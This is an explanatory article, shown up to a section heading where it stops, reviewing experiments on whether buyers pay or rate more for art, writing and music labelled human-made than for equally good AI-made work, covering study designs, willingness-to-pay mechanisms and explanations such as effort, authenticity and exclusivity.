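# Do people pay more for work they are told a human made? The experimental evidence

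## What a human premium is and how experiments measure it

A human premium is the extra amount people pay for a work because they know a human made it, compared with an equally good work by an AI system. Whether people pay one has become a pressing question because generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, music or working programs from a written request, now makes work that many people cannot tell from human work. If buyers care who made a song or picture as well as how good it is, some of them will keep paying for human work after AI has matched it, much as shoppers pay more for hand-made goods than for factory goods that do the same job. Otherwise, human makers will have to compete on quality and cost. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have run experiments on this question with art, writing, music, games and advice.

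A human premium is any extra amount people pay for a work because they are told a person made it. An example would be a reader paying more for a short story by a person than for an equally good one by an AI. Human and AI works usually differ in quality, though, so a difference in price between them mixes what buyers think of the work with what they think of its maker.

### The arithmetic of the premium

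Willingness to pay is the highest price a person would pay for something. Disclosure means telling people whether a human, an AI or both made a work. Researchers can record willingness to pay for human-made and AI-made work, each with and without disclosure, which gives four average prices. The prices below are invented.

| | Human works | AI works | Human minus AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers do not know who made them | £4.00 | £4.40 | −£0.40 |
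| Buyers know who made them | £4.30 | £4.00 | +£0.30 |

The blind gap is the price of human works minus the price of AI works when buyers do not know the maker, here −£0.40. These buyers like the AI works better. The disclosed gap is the same difference when buyers do know, here +£0.30. The human premium is what disclosure adds:

human premium = disclosed gap − blind gap = £0.30 − (−£0.40) = £0.70

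A shopkeeper who saw only the labelled prices would value human authorship at 30p instead of 70p, because the AI works' better quality offsets the other 40p. A premium also does not guarantee that human works sell for more. If the AI works improved until blind buyers paid £5.20 for them, the blind gap would be −£1.20, and the human works would still sell for 50p less when labelled, despite the 70p premium.

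The 70p also has two parts. Disclosure raised the price of human works by 30p and cut the price of AI works by 40p, so more of this premium comes from dislike of AI than from fondness for people. An experiment that shows only labelled works cannot separate the two parts, and one that includes buyers who see no label can separate them only roughly, because those buyers still guess who or what made each work.

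In many experiments, researchers ask participants to rate a work's beauty or originality and ask nothing about money. They report a rating penalty, which is how much lower the ratings are when the work carries an AI label.

### Three ways to hold quality fixed

In the most direct method, the label-swap design, everyone sees the same work and only the stated author differs. The blind gap is therefore zero by construction, and any difference in price between the two groups is the premium. Abel and Johnson (2025) used this design in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, with one short story written by the language model GPT-4.

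A label swap usually misleads some participants, because the work has one true author and half of them must believe it has another. Experimental economists have a strong norm against deception, and the journal *Experimental Economics* does not consider studies that deceive participants. The objection is partly ethical and partly practical, since people who have learned that experimenters lie may stop believing instructions, including the instruction that they will really have to pay. Economists generally object less to omitting information than to saying something false, and experiments often fall between the two. Abel and Johnson introduced a real novelist, described the story as representative of his writing, and told one group nothing more, then told everyone the truth at the end.

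A label, true or false, can also change what people believe about the work itself. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) points out that people who learn one fact about a thing revise their beliefs about other facts too. Survey respondents who read that a country is a democracy, for example, also change their minds about where it probably is. Similarly, a reader who is told halfway through a story that an AI wrote it may expect a duller ending. If she offers less for that reason, it would be wrong to count the drop as a premium for human authorship. Abel and Johnson's label did change what readers expected to happen in the part they had not yet read.

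Dafoe and colleagues tested several fixes on political survey questions. Asking people to think about the case in the abstract did not help. Spelling out background details worked for those details and closely related ones, but not for others. They recommend asking participants directly about things the label should not affect and checking that the groups give similar answers. Experiments on creative works can use a simpler safeguard by letting buyers experience the whole work before they name a price, which is easy for a print and hard for a novel. Some changes in belief are part of what researchers want to measure, as when a buyer pays more because she thinks a person took trouble over a picture.

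Researchers can avoid lying to participants by using matched works. Before the experiment, they choose different human and AI works that are about equally appealing and hard to tell apart, then label each one truthfully. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), a plan that economists wrote before auctioning prints and mugs with haiku on them, describes the procedure in detail. For the prints, online participants look at unlabelled pictures, knowing that half are human-made, and estimate the percentage chance that a human made each one. The researchers keep only pictures whose average estimate does not differ significantly from 50%. Another group then says what it would pay for a print of each picture. The researchers choose ten human pictures, spread evenly from the lowest average price to the highest, and pair each with the AI picture closest to it in average price. A last group rates the looks of these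 twenty pictures from 1 to 5, so that the analysis can adjust for remaining differences.

If the matching works, the blind gap is close to zero and the disclosed gap is the premium. If the matching is off by 10p, so is the premium, and an auction with only labelled items can't reveal the error. The matching also depends on the tastes of the people who took the pre-tests, and on prices they never had to pay. The filter removes every picture that looks obviously human or obviously machine-made, so the result applies only to works whose origin buyers can't tell without a label. It doesn't measure what a collector would pay for visible brushwork.

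The remaining method is to vary both a work's true origin and whether buyers are told it, which fills all four cells of the table above with real prices. The premium is the price gap between human and AI work when origin is disclosed, minus the gap when it is not. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) does this with computer games, and ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes a music experiment with the same design. Every label is true, and the works can differ in quality because the subtraction removes that difference.

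A crossed design gives a less precise estimate than a label swap with the same number of participants. Suppose N people each name one price, and those prices have a standard deviation (SD, a measure of their spread around the average) of σ. A label swap splits the people into two groups, and the standard error of the premium, its typical error from the luck of who took part, is 2σ/√N. A crossed design splits them into four groups and combines four averages, each from fewer people, so the standard error is 4σ/√N. It therefore needs four times as many participants to match the label swap's precision. Having each person price several works recovers some of the lost precision.

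The subtraction can also give a wrong answer with no sign of error, because it assumes that blind buyers can't tell which works are AI-made. If they recognised every AI work on sight, they would already be paying the disclosed prices, £4.30 and £4.00 in the example. Both gaps would then be +£0.30, and the calculation would give a premium of zero even though these buyers' true premium is 70p. Careful researchers therefore ask some blind buyers to guess who made each work, as Conlon and Schwardmann did.

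### Prices people state and prices people pay

The easiest way to learn what someone would pay is to ask, but people tend to state too high a price when they don't have to pay it. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies that had measured both hypothetical and real prices for the same product, and found that the hypothetical price was 21% higher on average. Economists call this overstatement hypothetical bias. One reason for it is that people don't consider their budget when the money is imaginary. Another is that people who are unsure what a product is worth to them have trouble putting a price on it. The bias was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods, which buyers go out of their way to find and which presumably include original art.

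*The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons in 50 papers, reports a much larger gap, with hypothetical prices 3.2 times actual ones. But that review covers contingent valuation, a survey method that economists use mostly for things with no market price, so the 21% seems the better guide for a song or a print.

If people overstated what they would pay by 21% regardless of the label, a 70p premium would appear as about 85p, but no premium would appear where none existed. It would be more serious if people overstated by different amounts for different labels. In a hypothetical experiment, people can say they would pay extra to support a living writer without having to spend the money. If they say this more readily than they do it, the experiment could find a premium even when people would not actually pay more for human work.

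Researchers therefore prefer an incentivised price, which people state under rules that can make them pay and that reward them for stating their true value. Not every study enforces these rules. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of AI-written text, participants had a $15 bonus to bid with and read a full explanation of the rules, but the researchers never carried out the payments.

### Why honesty pays

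In the random-price method, also known as the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, a person names the maximum price she would pay for an item, and the researchers then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than her maximum, she buys at the drawn price. Otherwise she pays nothing and gets nothing. Her maximum therefore affects whether she buys, but not the price she pays. If researchers simply charged people the price they named, a sensible buyer would name less than the item is worth to her and hope for a bargain.

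Suppose someone values an item at 30 cents and every price from $0 to $1 is equally likely, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which used a spinner to draw the price. If she names 50 cents instead of 30, the outcome changes only when the price lands between 30 and 50 cents. She then has to pay more than the item is worth to her, say 45 cents. If she names 20 cents, the outcome changes only when the price lands between 20 and 30 cents, and she misses a purchase she would have been glad to make.

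| Maximum she names | Average gain over all draws |
|---|---|
| 20 cents | 4.0 cents |
| 30 cents (the truth) | 4.5 cents |
| 50 cents | 2.5 cents |

If her true value is v and she names b, both in dollars, the chance that the draw falls between the two is |b − v|, and when it does she loses |b − v|/2 on average. Her expected loss is therefore (b − v)²/2. If the item is worth 30 cents to her, naming 50 cents costs her 2 cents on average, and naming 20 cents costs her half a cent. She does best by naming her true value, whatever it is. But the loss shrinks with the square of the error, so naming 35 cents instead of 30 costs her an eighth of a cent on average, and few people will think hard to save that.

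In a second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, other people's bids set the price instead of a random draw. Everyone submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a print at £4. If the best rival bid is £3, she wins by bidding £4 and gains £1. Bidding £5 would gain her nothing more, since she would still pay £3, and bidding £2.50 would lose her the print. If the best rival bid is £4.50, she loses by bidding £4 and pays nothing, while a bid of £5 would make her pay £4.50 for a print she values at £4. She therefore has no reason to bid anything but her true value, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. *Valuing AI Art* describes a planned experiment in which groups of four bid on ten items, each person has £12 to spend, and one round drawn at random counts. Since any round might be the one that counts,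 participants have a reason to bid honestly in all of them.

People follow this theory only loosely. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, gave participants a card worth a known sum of money and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it back. The right answer was the card's value, but only 15.5% of answers matched it under the random-price method and about 20% in a second-price auction. Answers averaged 29 cents too high under the random-price method and 16 cents too low in the auction. When the highest possible price rose from $4 to $6, people asked about 42 cents more for a card still worth $1. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* suggests that such range effects can arise without dishonesty, because people have to work out what a thing is worth to them, and the range changes how much effort it makes sense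 to spend on that.

Drichoutis and colleagues also found that answers were no worse when the payments were purely hypothetical. This does not fit well with the 21%, but buying a human-made picture might let people support a cause or keep up an image, which a card worth exactly $1 does not.

These errors matter less for the human premium, because an error that affects human and AI works alike cancels when one price is subtracted from the other. They still add noise, and they make raw amounts a poor basis for comparing experiments that used different price ranges.

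### How large, and how sure

To compare a study in pence with a study on a ten-point scale, researchers divide each difference by its standard deviation:

effect size in SD = difference between the group averages ÷ SD of the answers

For *Valuing AI Art*, the researchers planned for 252 people per group, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 58p in bids. That difference is 0.25 standard deviations, assuming a standard deviation of £2.33, as in an earlier experiment.

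Now suppose the auctions showed a premium of 30p for human works. With those numbers the standard error is about 21p, so the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, would run from −11p to +71p. The result would be "not significant" because the interval includes zero. That would not show that buyers do not care who made the work, since the interval also includes a premium of 71p. If the true premium were 30p, an experiment of this size would fail to find a significant difference about seven times in ten.

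It is therefore useful to ask how large a premium a null result rules out. Abel and Johnson's data exclude an effect on price above 0.18 SD, but that still allows a premium of about 3 cents on a story for which readers offered 18 cents on average, or a sixth of the price.

Effect sizes in SD can make a label seem to affect ratings more than prices, even when it lowers both by the same proportion. Ratings tend to cluster, while prices spread out because some people would pay nothing and others several pounds. Suppose a label lowers everyone's rating of a work, and the price they would pay for it, by a tenth. An average rating of 7 with an SD of 2 falls to 6.3, a drop of 0.35 SD. An average price of £4 with an SD of £2.33 falls to £3.60, a drop of 0.17 SD, about half as large.

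## Why buyers might pay more for human work

A buyer who offers 30p more for a print because a person made it may take the label as a sign that the print is better than it looks, or she may want a person to have made it even if it is no better. Both reasons produce the same premium in an experiment. If the label is only a sign of quality, the premium should disappear once AI work is as good and buyers know it. If buyers want a human maker for its own sake, the premium could last however much AI improves.

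### Labels as guesses about quality

On the sceptical view, buyers of most goods care about the product and use the label only to guess how good it is. Few people know who designed their kettle, and few would pay to find out. Suppose such a buyer values a print at a weighted average of what she sees in it and what she expects from that kind of maker, and puts weight k on her own eyes. When the same print carries a human label instead of an AI label, what she sees stays the same and only her expectation changes. The premium is then

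premium = (1 − k) × (expected value of human prints − expected value of AI prints) + h

where h is whatever she would pay for human authorship in itself. The sceptic thinks h is zero for most goods. If she expects human prints to be worth £5 and AI prints £3, and trusts her eyes and her expectations equally (k = 0.5), she pays £1 more for the human label. If she has studied the print closely and k has risen to 0.9, she pays 20p more.

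Matching works for quality does not remove a premium that comes from buyers' different expectations of human and AI work, because buyers don't know the works are matched. The premium shrinks when buyers can fully judge the work for themselves or learn that AI works are as good. It turns negative for goods they expect AI to make better.

A buyer's expectations may be wrong or out of date. Someone who last looked closely at AI pictures when the hands often had six fingers may still mark down every picture with an AI label. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers who overlook false beliefs will mistake them for tastes. The paper is about discrimination between groups of people. Fewer than 7% of the studies it reviewed had considered inaccurate beliefs, and it found that discrimination fell when people received accurate information.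 A researcher who attributes the whole premium for human art to a taste for human work could be making the same mistake.

People judge quality partly by effort. In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) gave people a poem and told some of them that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others that he had spent 18. Those who were told 18 hours thought the poem was better and expected it to sell for more. In another experiment, people compared two abstract paintings and tended to prefer the one they believed had taken longer, even if they had art training. The researchers also showed people photographs of medieval arms and armour, and the stated hours mattered more when the photograph was poor. That fits the formula, since a poor photograph lowers k.

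An AI system can produce a picture in seconds, so on this account an AI label lowers people's expectations of the picture. The premium should be largest for goods that are hard to judge, such as poems and abstract paintings, and small for a game the buyer can try out. Evidence that a person worked hard while using AI should restore some of the lost value, which is the idea behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey on visible effort.

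Effort does not seem to be the whole explanation, however. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate artworks labelled as human-created or AI-created. The effort and story that people saw behind a work changed how much the label affected ratings of liking and beauty, but not ratings of profundity or worth, the measure closest to a price. The label's effect on those two ratings depended instead on people's general attitude to AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) also cites an experiment in which AI labels lowered evaluations even though participants said they could not tell the works apart.

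### Veblen's spoon and the handmade effect

The American economist Thorstein Veblen described a buyer whose h is very large in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). At the time, a hand-wrought silver spoon cost ten to twenty dollars, and a machine-made aluminium one that worked about as well cost ten to twenty cents. Veblen imagined an owner who discovers that her hand-wrought spoon is a machine-made imitation, so good that only a trained eye could detect it. He wrote that her pleasure in its beauty would drop at once by eighty or ninety per cent. She already knows how the spoon looks and works, so she cannot be revising a guess about either.

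Veblen thought people admire handmade things for being expensive and mistake that admiration for a sense of beauty. They even come to value the small irregularities of handwork, because smooth, regular goods are cheap. If he was right, people should pay a premium for costly goods that others will see, such as a painting in the living room, and have little reason to pay one for a song they hear alone on headphones. The premium should survive even when AI work is just as good, and it should grow as AI work gets cheaper, because human work then becomes a clearer sign of money. Veblen ran no experiment, and he was guessing when he wrote that a supposedly hand-wrought spoon would lose eighty or ninety per cent of its utility once it was found to be an imitation.

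In *The Handmade Effect*, Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (2015) ran four studies in which they described products as either handmade or machine-made. People found the products more attractive when they believed them to be handmade. The researchers concluded that this was largely because people feel that a handmade product contains its maker's love. Perceived love still explained part of the effect after they adjusted for effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride.

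That adjustment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people who like a product tend to rate it highly on everything in the same questionnaire. The studies of gifts are more convincing. Participants had a stronger intention to buy the handmade version when the gift was for someone they loved, but not when it was for a more distant acquaintance. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they were buying it to convey love than when they wanted the best-performing product. If people valued handmade products only as a sign of quality, they should have preferred them in all these cases. If love explains the premium, people should pay more for handmade gifts and keepsakes however good the machine-made alternative is, but little more for things they buy to do a job.

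Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) compared human labour with robots and AI in *Preference for Human (vs. Robotic) Labor Is Stronger in Symbolic Consumption Contexts*. In studies covering posters, eyeglasses and tattoos, people preferred human labour more strongly for more symbolic goods, meaning those that people use to express their beliefs or personality. The researchers' explanation was that people want such goods to be unique, and associate uniqueness more with human labour than with robotic labour. A premium of this kind would remain even if the human and AI works were equally appealing, since two equally attractive posters can differ in how unique they seem. It could still fade if people came to think of AI products as unique too, which is possible because a generative system can make a different picture for every customer.

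These studies mostly measured preference and intention to buy, which do not always match what people will pay. Zhang, Bai and Ma (2022) found that people were willing to pay more for T-shirts and mugs designed by AI than for ones designed by people. T-shirts are highly symbolic for a cheap good, so this result is hard to reconcile with the symbolic account.

### A maker's mind and a maker's income

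Some buyers may want contact with another person through the work. In *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026) report six studies in which people judged art more authentic when it seemed to reveal the creator's experiences, emotions and intentions. This would explain why AI art can feel inauthentic even when it is technically impressive, why a replica of a human painting can feel authentic, and why audiences object when an artist tells someone else's story.

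If people pay more for human work because it reveals something of its maker's mind, they should pay more for human-made love songs, memoirs and personal poems, but rarely for human-made wallpaper or product photographs. The premium would remain even if AI work were equally good, because a reader moved by a poem about grief may lose interest on learning that the author has never lost anyone. Human work that reveals nothing about its maker, as a jingle might, would not earn the premium. Consistent with this, marketing researchers found that disclosing AI involvement did less harm to art that people saw as commercially motivated, such as stock images. Disclosure also did less harm when the artist had trained the system on a chosen set of pictures than when the artist had only typed a prompt into a ready-made generator.

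However, people who find a work less authentic do not always pay less for it. Abel and Johnson found that readers who knew an AI had written a story judged it less authentic but gave up about as much of their pay to read the rest as other readers did.

A buyer may also pay more to help an artist earn a living. If so, it should matter who receives the money. She would pay extra for a living painter's print and much less for one whose proceeds go to a gallery, and she might pay just as much for a picture the painter made with AI. The quality of the work should not affect how much extra she pays. In an experiment where the money goes back to the researchers, this motive gives buyers no reason to pay more unless they assume that the artist gets a share.

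The nearest evidence comes from research on artists whose names people type into image generators. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) sets out four conditions for compensating these artists afterwards to be viable: people use the names often, the names change what typical buyers prefer, buyers are willing to pay more as a result, and producers have enough incentive to share the money. The researchers offer evidence that these conditions hold. According to Emory Business, a publication of Emory University's business school, they generated pictures of subjects such as Willy Wonka, with and without the name of an artist such as Frida Kahlo in the prompt, and asked people to consider buying them on T-shirts or as wall art.

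But adding an artist's name also made the pictures better looking, so a higher price may not reflect concern for the artist. A cleaner test would show everyone the same picture and vary only whether the artist receives a share of the price.

### Owning what others cannot have

Some people value a thing more because other people want it and cannot have it. Imas and Madarasz (2023) turned this into a formal model in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*. A stripped-down version is

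value to the buyer = value of the thing itself + α × how much others want it but cannot have it

where α measures how much she enjoys having what others lack. In their experiments, willingness to pay roughly doubled when participants learned that a random subset of people would have no chance to get the product, although the product was identical. Participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off. Chance decided who missed out, so the exclusion gave no hint about quality either. In auctions, the researchers barred some people at random from bidding, and the remaining bidders bid substantially more.

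Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, then studied AI art with Graelin Mandel and describes the result in *What will be scarce?*, an April 2026 essay. People bid for physical art prints. They were told how much AI had contributed to a print, which varied, and whether it was the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-generated art by 21%.

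These percentages measure how much each kind of art gained from exclusivity, but the size of the human premium also depends on the starting prices. In the table below, both kinds of print start at a made-up price of £10.

| | One of many copies | Only copy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made print | £10.00 | £14.40 |
| AI-generated print | £10.00 | £12.10 |

In this example, buyers pay the same for human-made and AI prints that exist in many copies, but when only one copy exists they pay £2.30 more for a human-made print than for an AI one. Exclusivity raised the price of a human print relative to an AI print by 19% (1.44 ÷ 1.21 = 1.19), whatever the real starting prices were.

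Imas concludes that people see anything AI has touched as reproducible, however many copies the seller claims to have made. This would reduce the value of exclusivity but not eliminate it, since the AI prints still gained 21% from it. His model also allows another explanation. Exclusivity is worth more when other people want the thing, and bidders may have thought few others would want an AI print. A credible guarantee that nobody can ever make the picture again would raise bids for an AI print if bidders doubted its rarity, but would do little if they thought it unpopular.

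On either reading, the extra value applies to single originals and limited editions. Most songs, novels and games sell in unlimited copies, so a musician on a streaming service would gain nothing from it. Human work may also benefit from comparison with AI work. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* describes how the same picture can seem more creative beside AI-labelled works than beside human-labelled ones.

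Buyers who pay more for human work because it is exclusive would still do so even if AI work were just as good. Exclusivity can have little effect on prices in the games market run by Conlon and Schwardmann, where people paid to play a stranger's game, so that market mainly tests the other explanations.

### From art prints to the whole economy

Imas uses the print experiment to argue that if AI makes ordinary goods very cheap, a growing share of spending will go to goods that AI cannot make exclusive. Cheaper goods would in effect make people richer, and richer people change what they buy. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, although Americans eat more, because people who can afford enough food spend their extra income on other things. The economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimated that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors,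 and changes in relative prices for the rest. Imas argues that the wish to have what others lack is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison, so people will keep spending on it as they get richer.

He calls this part of the economy the relational sector. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined it as goods and services valued partly because a human was involved, and he includes teaching, nursing and hospitality along with art. An experiment on prints is weak evidence about nursing. A patient may well prefer a human nurse, but probably for her attention, not because other patients cannot have her.

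The economic historian's evidence also seems to support the sceptic, because machine-made shirts and chairs displaced most artisans even though handmade ones remained on sale. Imas replies that most households could afford only basic goods, and that they will spend differently once the basics cost almost nothing. He points out that billionaires buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food.

The economist Philip Trammell objected in the comments below the essay. He wrote that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on artisanal goods since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still about zero. The likely reason is that inventors kept producing new things to buy, and Trammell expects advanced AI to speed this up. He thinks predicting everyone's future spending from that of billionaires is like predicting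 an American's budget today from that of a rich man in medieval England. Label experiments cannot settle this dispute, because they measure what people will pay for human work given the alternatives that exist now.

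## Ratings of pictures and texts labelled human or AI

Most experiments on human and AI work ask people to rate it, because ratings are cheaper to collect than purchases. Most find that people rate work lower when it is labelled AI, though the difference tends to be small. The difference varies with which quality people rate and whether they see both labels or only one.

Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2017 to 2024, and the AI works in it came from the systems of those years. A weak system does not bias an experiment that swaps the labels on the same work, but the penalty for the AI label partly reflects what people expected of AI when they read it. A reader who saw the name ChatGPT beside a poem in March 2023, four months after the program's release, had little experience to judge by. The penalty sizes below therefore describe opinion at the time.

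### One picture, two labels

Bellaiche and colleagues showed 149 participants thirty AI-generated paintings from the website ArtBreeder. Half were abstract and half showed a recognisable figure or object. Each participant saw every painting with a randomly chosen label, either "human-created" or "AI-created", and answered four questions about it on scales from 1 to 5.

| What people rated | Advantage of the human label |
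|---|---|
| How much they liked it | 0.17 SD |
| How beautiful it was | 0.22 SD |
| How profound it was | 0.47 SD |
| How much money it would be worth | 0.61 SD |

The label affected ratings of a painting's meaning or value two to three times as much as ratings of its beauty. We would expect this if people judge beauty for themselves but rely on the label for qualities they cannot see. In a second experiment, 148 new participants liked the same paintings about a quarter of a point more when they were labelled as human-made.

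The design drew a lot of attention to the label. Participants saw the two labels in random order and had to say which one each of the thirty paintings carried. People in a gallery or shop rarely think about the maker that often, so these effects are probably larger than they would be for a casual buyer.

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people. Half of the 28 images were lesser-known works by artists such as Andy Warhol and Paul Gauguin, and half were AI pictures in the same styles. In a pilot, people guessed each picture's origin on a scale from 1 (definitely human) to 6 (definitely AI). The human pictures averaged 2.60 and the AI pictures 2.65, so people could not tell them apart and tended to take both kinds for human work.

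In the first experiment, 119 people rated all 28 pictures on eight 7-point scales. The researchers had paired pictures of matching style and randomly assigned the labels within each pair. Pictures labelled AI scored 0.18 points lower on average. The gap was 0.45 points for how expensive a picture seemed, 0.30 for skill and 0.12 for liking. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

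Horton and colleagues report an overall gap of 0.51 SD, nominally three times Bellaiche's effect on liking, but the two figures are divided by different SDs. Horton and colleagues used the SD of each person's own gap between the two labels, which is small because people rate fairly consistently. On that measure, Bellaiche's effect on worth would be 0.82 instead of 0.61. Ratings of the same pictures in Horton's pilot had an SD of 1.21, and the gap of 0.18 points is about 0.15 of that. The two experiments therefore agree that the AI label carries a small penalty for general appeal and a larger one for apparent value.

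Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, also found that people appreciated art less when the introduction named an AI as its maker. Seeing the art did not significantly change what they thought about AI as an artist or about careers in art. AI labels may not lower ratings of originality, however. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, describes a study of works that a person and an AI had supposedly made together. People found the works less deep, authentic and attractive, but more original, as the AI's stated share increased.

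### What people said a painting was worth

From their third experiment on, Horton and colleagues asked participants for prices in dollars. Participants read that the pictures were physical paintings on sale at the Lenham Private Gallery, which the researchers had invented. They also read that the gallery's paintings usually sold for between $50 and $220, with most at $150. One label named a human painter, such as Jamie Kendricks, and the other named an AI program that paints "entirely of its own accord".

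In the fourth experiment, 789 people each judged two paintings in a fixed order. The table gives their average answers for the second painting, which was the same in all three groups.

| | Human label, after a human-labelled painting | Human label, after an AI-labelled painting | AI label, after a human-labelled painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 4.85 | 4.24 |
| Value in dollars | $148 | $153 | $112 |
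| Estimated hours of painting | 36 | 33 | 18 |

The AI label cut the stated value by a quarter and the estimated working time by half. In the sixth experiment, which ran in 2023 with 527 people and pictures from the image generator Midjourney, the AI label cut the value by 62%. This doesn't establish that the penalty more than doubled, because the pictures were different and a few very high guesses can greatly change an average of open-ended dollar estimates. Participants valued a second painting, by an artist working with an AI, $127 below the human-labelled one and $30 above the AI-labelled one. The standard errors of these differences were $36 and $5, which suggests that a few very high guesses did affect the averages.

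The middle column of the table shows that human work was rated higher when compared with AI work, with its creativity rating rising from 4.62 to 4.85. The fifth experiment repeated this with 709 people chosen to represent the US population and a wider set of pictures, and the creativity rating rose from 4.95 to 5.14. The evidence that artists would earn more from the comparison is much weaker. In the fourth experiment the stated value rose by $5, well within what chance could produce. In the fifth it rose from $133 to $168, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.087), and the standard error was again three times as large in the group with the higher average.

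Comparison also changed how much credit people gave an artist who used AI. Participants put the human's share of the work at 54% when the collaborative painting followed an AI-labelled one, and at 37% when it followed a human-labelled one.

### Side by side or one at a time

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether the penalty for pictures exists. Neef and colleagues noticed that those that found it had mostly shown each participant both labels, while most of those that did not find it had shown each participant only one. In May 2023 they tested this on 952 German internet users, with twenty pictures from Midjourney. One group saw all twenty under an AI label, and another saw all twenty under a human label. Two further groups saw ten of each in random order, with the labels swapped between the groups. Everyone rated how attractive each picture was and whether they would buy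 it.

| | Human label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would buy, one label only | 3.17 | 3.07 | 0.10 |
| Would buy, both labels mixed | 3.38 | 3.12 | 0.26 |
| Attractive, one label only | 3.98 | 3.91 | 0.07 |
| Attractive, both labels mixed | 4.28 | 4.05 | 0.23 |

The mixed rows average two sets of ten pictures. When people saw only one label, the differences were not significant. When they saw both, the differences in intention to buy were significant, at 0.19 and 0.23 SD in the two sets, and so was one of the two differences in attractiveness. AI-labelled pictures scored about the same in either setting, but human-labelled pictures scored higher when shown among AI-labelled ones than when shown alone. Neef and colleagues conclude that people rate human art higher when it competes with AI art, rather than rating AI art lower.

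The results do not quite establish that the penalty appears only when people see both labels. When people saw only one label, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in intention to buy ran from −0.10 to 0.27 SD, which includes the differences found with mixed labels. The rise for human-labelled pictures is better evidence, because it was significant for both questions and both sets of pictures. People who see both labels might also guess the purpose of the experiment and answer to suit it, but the researchers excluded only two participants for working out what the study was about.

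Other experiments found a penalty even when people did not see both labels. In Horton's second experiment, 415 people saw pictures that all had an AI label, pictures with no label, or a set they knew to be a mixture. The AI-labelled pictures seemed less expensive and less skilful than the unlabelled ones, but the penalties for colourfulness and complexity had gone. In the fifth experiment, people valued the first painting less when it had an AI label, before they had seen the second. In the experiments on writing described below, each reader saw one text, and there was a penalty nearly every time. Showing people both labels probably enlarges the penalty and spreads it to qualities they can see for themselves, but the effect on apparent value persists without the comparison.

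An online shop that tags its AI pictures resembles the mixed groups, and a publisher who commissions one cover illustration resembles the groups with one label.

### Whom people credit when there is no label

Most pictures and poems online have no reliable label, and people may like AI work better when they don't know what it is. Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues, in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), showed people pairs of artworks, one by a human and one by DALL·E 2, an image generator from 2022. People preferred the AI picture. A separate group could identify the AI pictures more often than chance, so the preference did not depend on the AI pictures being indistinguishable from human work.

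People still form a belief about who made a work when it has no label. The October 2026 paper *Beauty Is Human* analyses a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. Over 11,000 readers judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and most also named a favourite. The median reader got 60% right. Readers judged their own favourite human-made 77% of the time, while other readers judged the same pictures human-made 55% of the time. After adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone, the researchers found that being someone's favourite raised the chance of a "human" verdict by 22 percentage points. The rise was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites.

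In every opinion group, including the readers who thought least of AI art, at least a third chose a favourite picture that was made by AI but that they believed was human work. Of the readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those believed a human had made it. Of the readers with the highest opinion, 60% chose an AI-made favourite, and 56% of those believed a human had made it.

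It is hard to tell whether readers credit people with whatever moves them or enjoy a picture more because they already suspect a person made it. The blog asked for the favourite last, so readers could have chosen from the pictures they had already judged human. The researchers therefore also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who had written each one. Each extra point on a 7-point scale of how good a poem was raised the chance that a reader judged it human by 11.5 percentage points. Readers gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 and the human ones, which included poems by Shakespeare and Dickinson, 4.18, so their guesses were badly wrong.

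The poetry experiment also shows that people's own guesses about authorship can matter about as much as a label. Poems that a reader judged human scored 0.89 points higher than poems the same reader judged AI-made, after adjusting for which poem it was. Among other participants, who were given an author, those who saw a poet's name scored the poems 0.81 points higher than those who were told an AI program wrote them. The second figure includes any effect of the poet's fame.

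These guesses give an idea of how far a crossed design can misstate the human premium when blind buyers have beliefs about the maker. Suppose buyers pay the full premium h when they are sure a person made a work, nothing extra when they are sure an AI did, and a proportionate amount in between. Let p be the average probability that blind buyers give to human authorship, with one value for works that really are human and another for AI works. Subtracting the blind gap from the disclosed gap then gives

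measured premium = h × [1 − (p for human works − p for AI works)]

In the blog's test, people judged 63% of the human pictures and 42% of the AI pictures to be human. If we use those shares as the values of p, an experiment with similar pictures would measure 79% of the true premium, so a true premium of 70p would appear as 55p. For the poems, the shares were 55% for human work and 61% for AI work, so the same premium would appear as 74p.

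### Sixteen experiments with stories and poems

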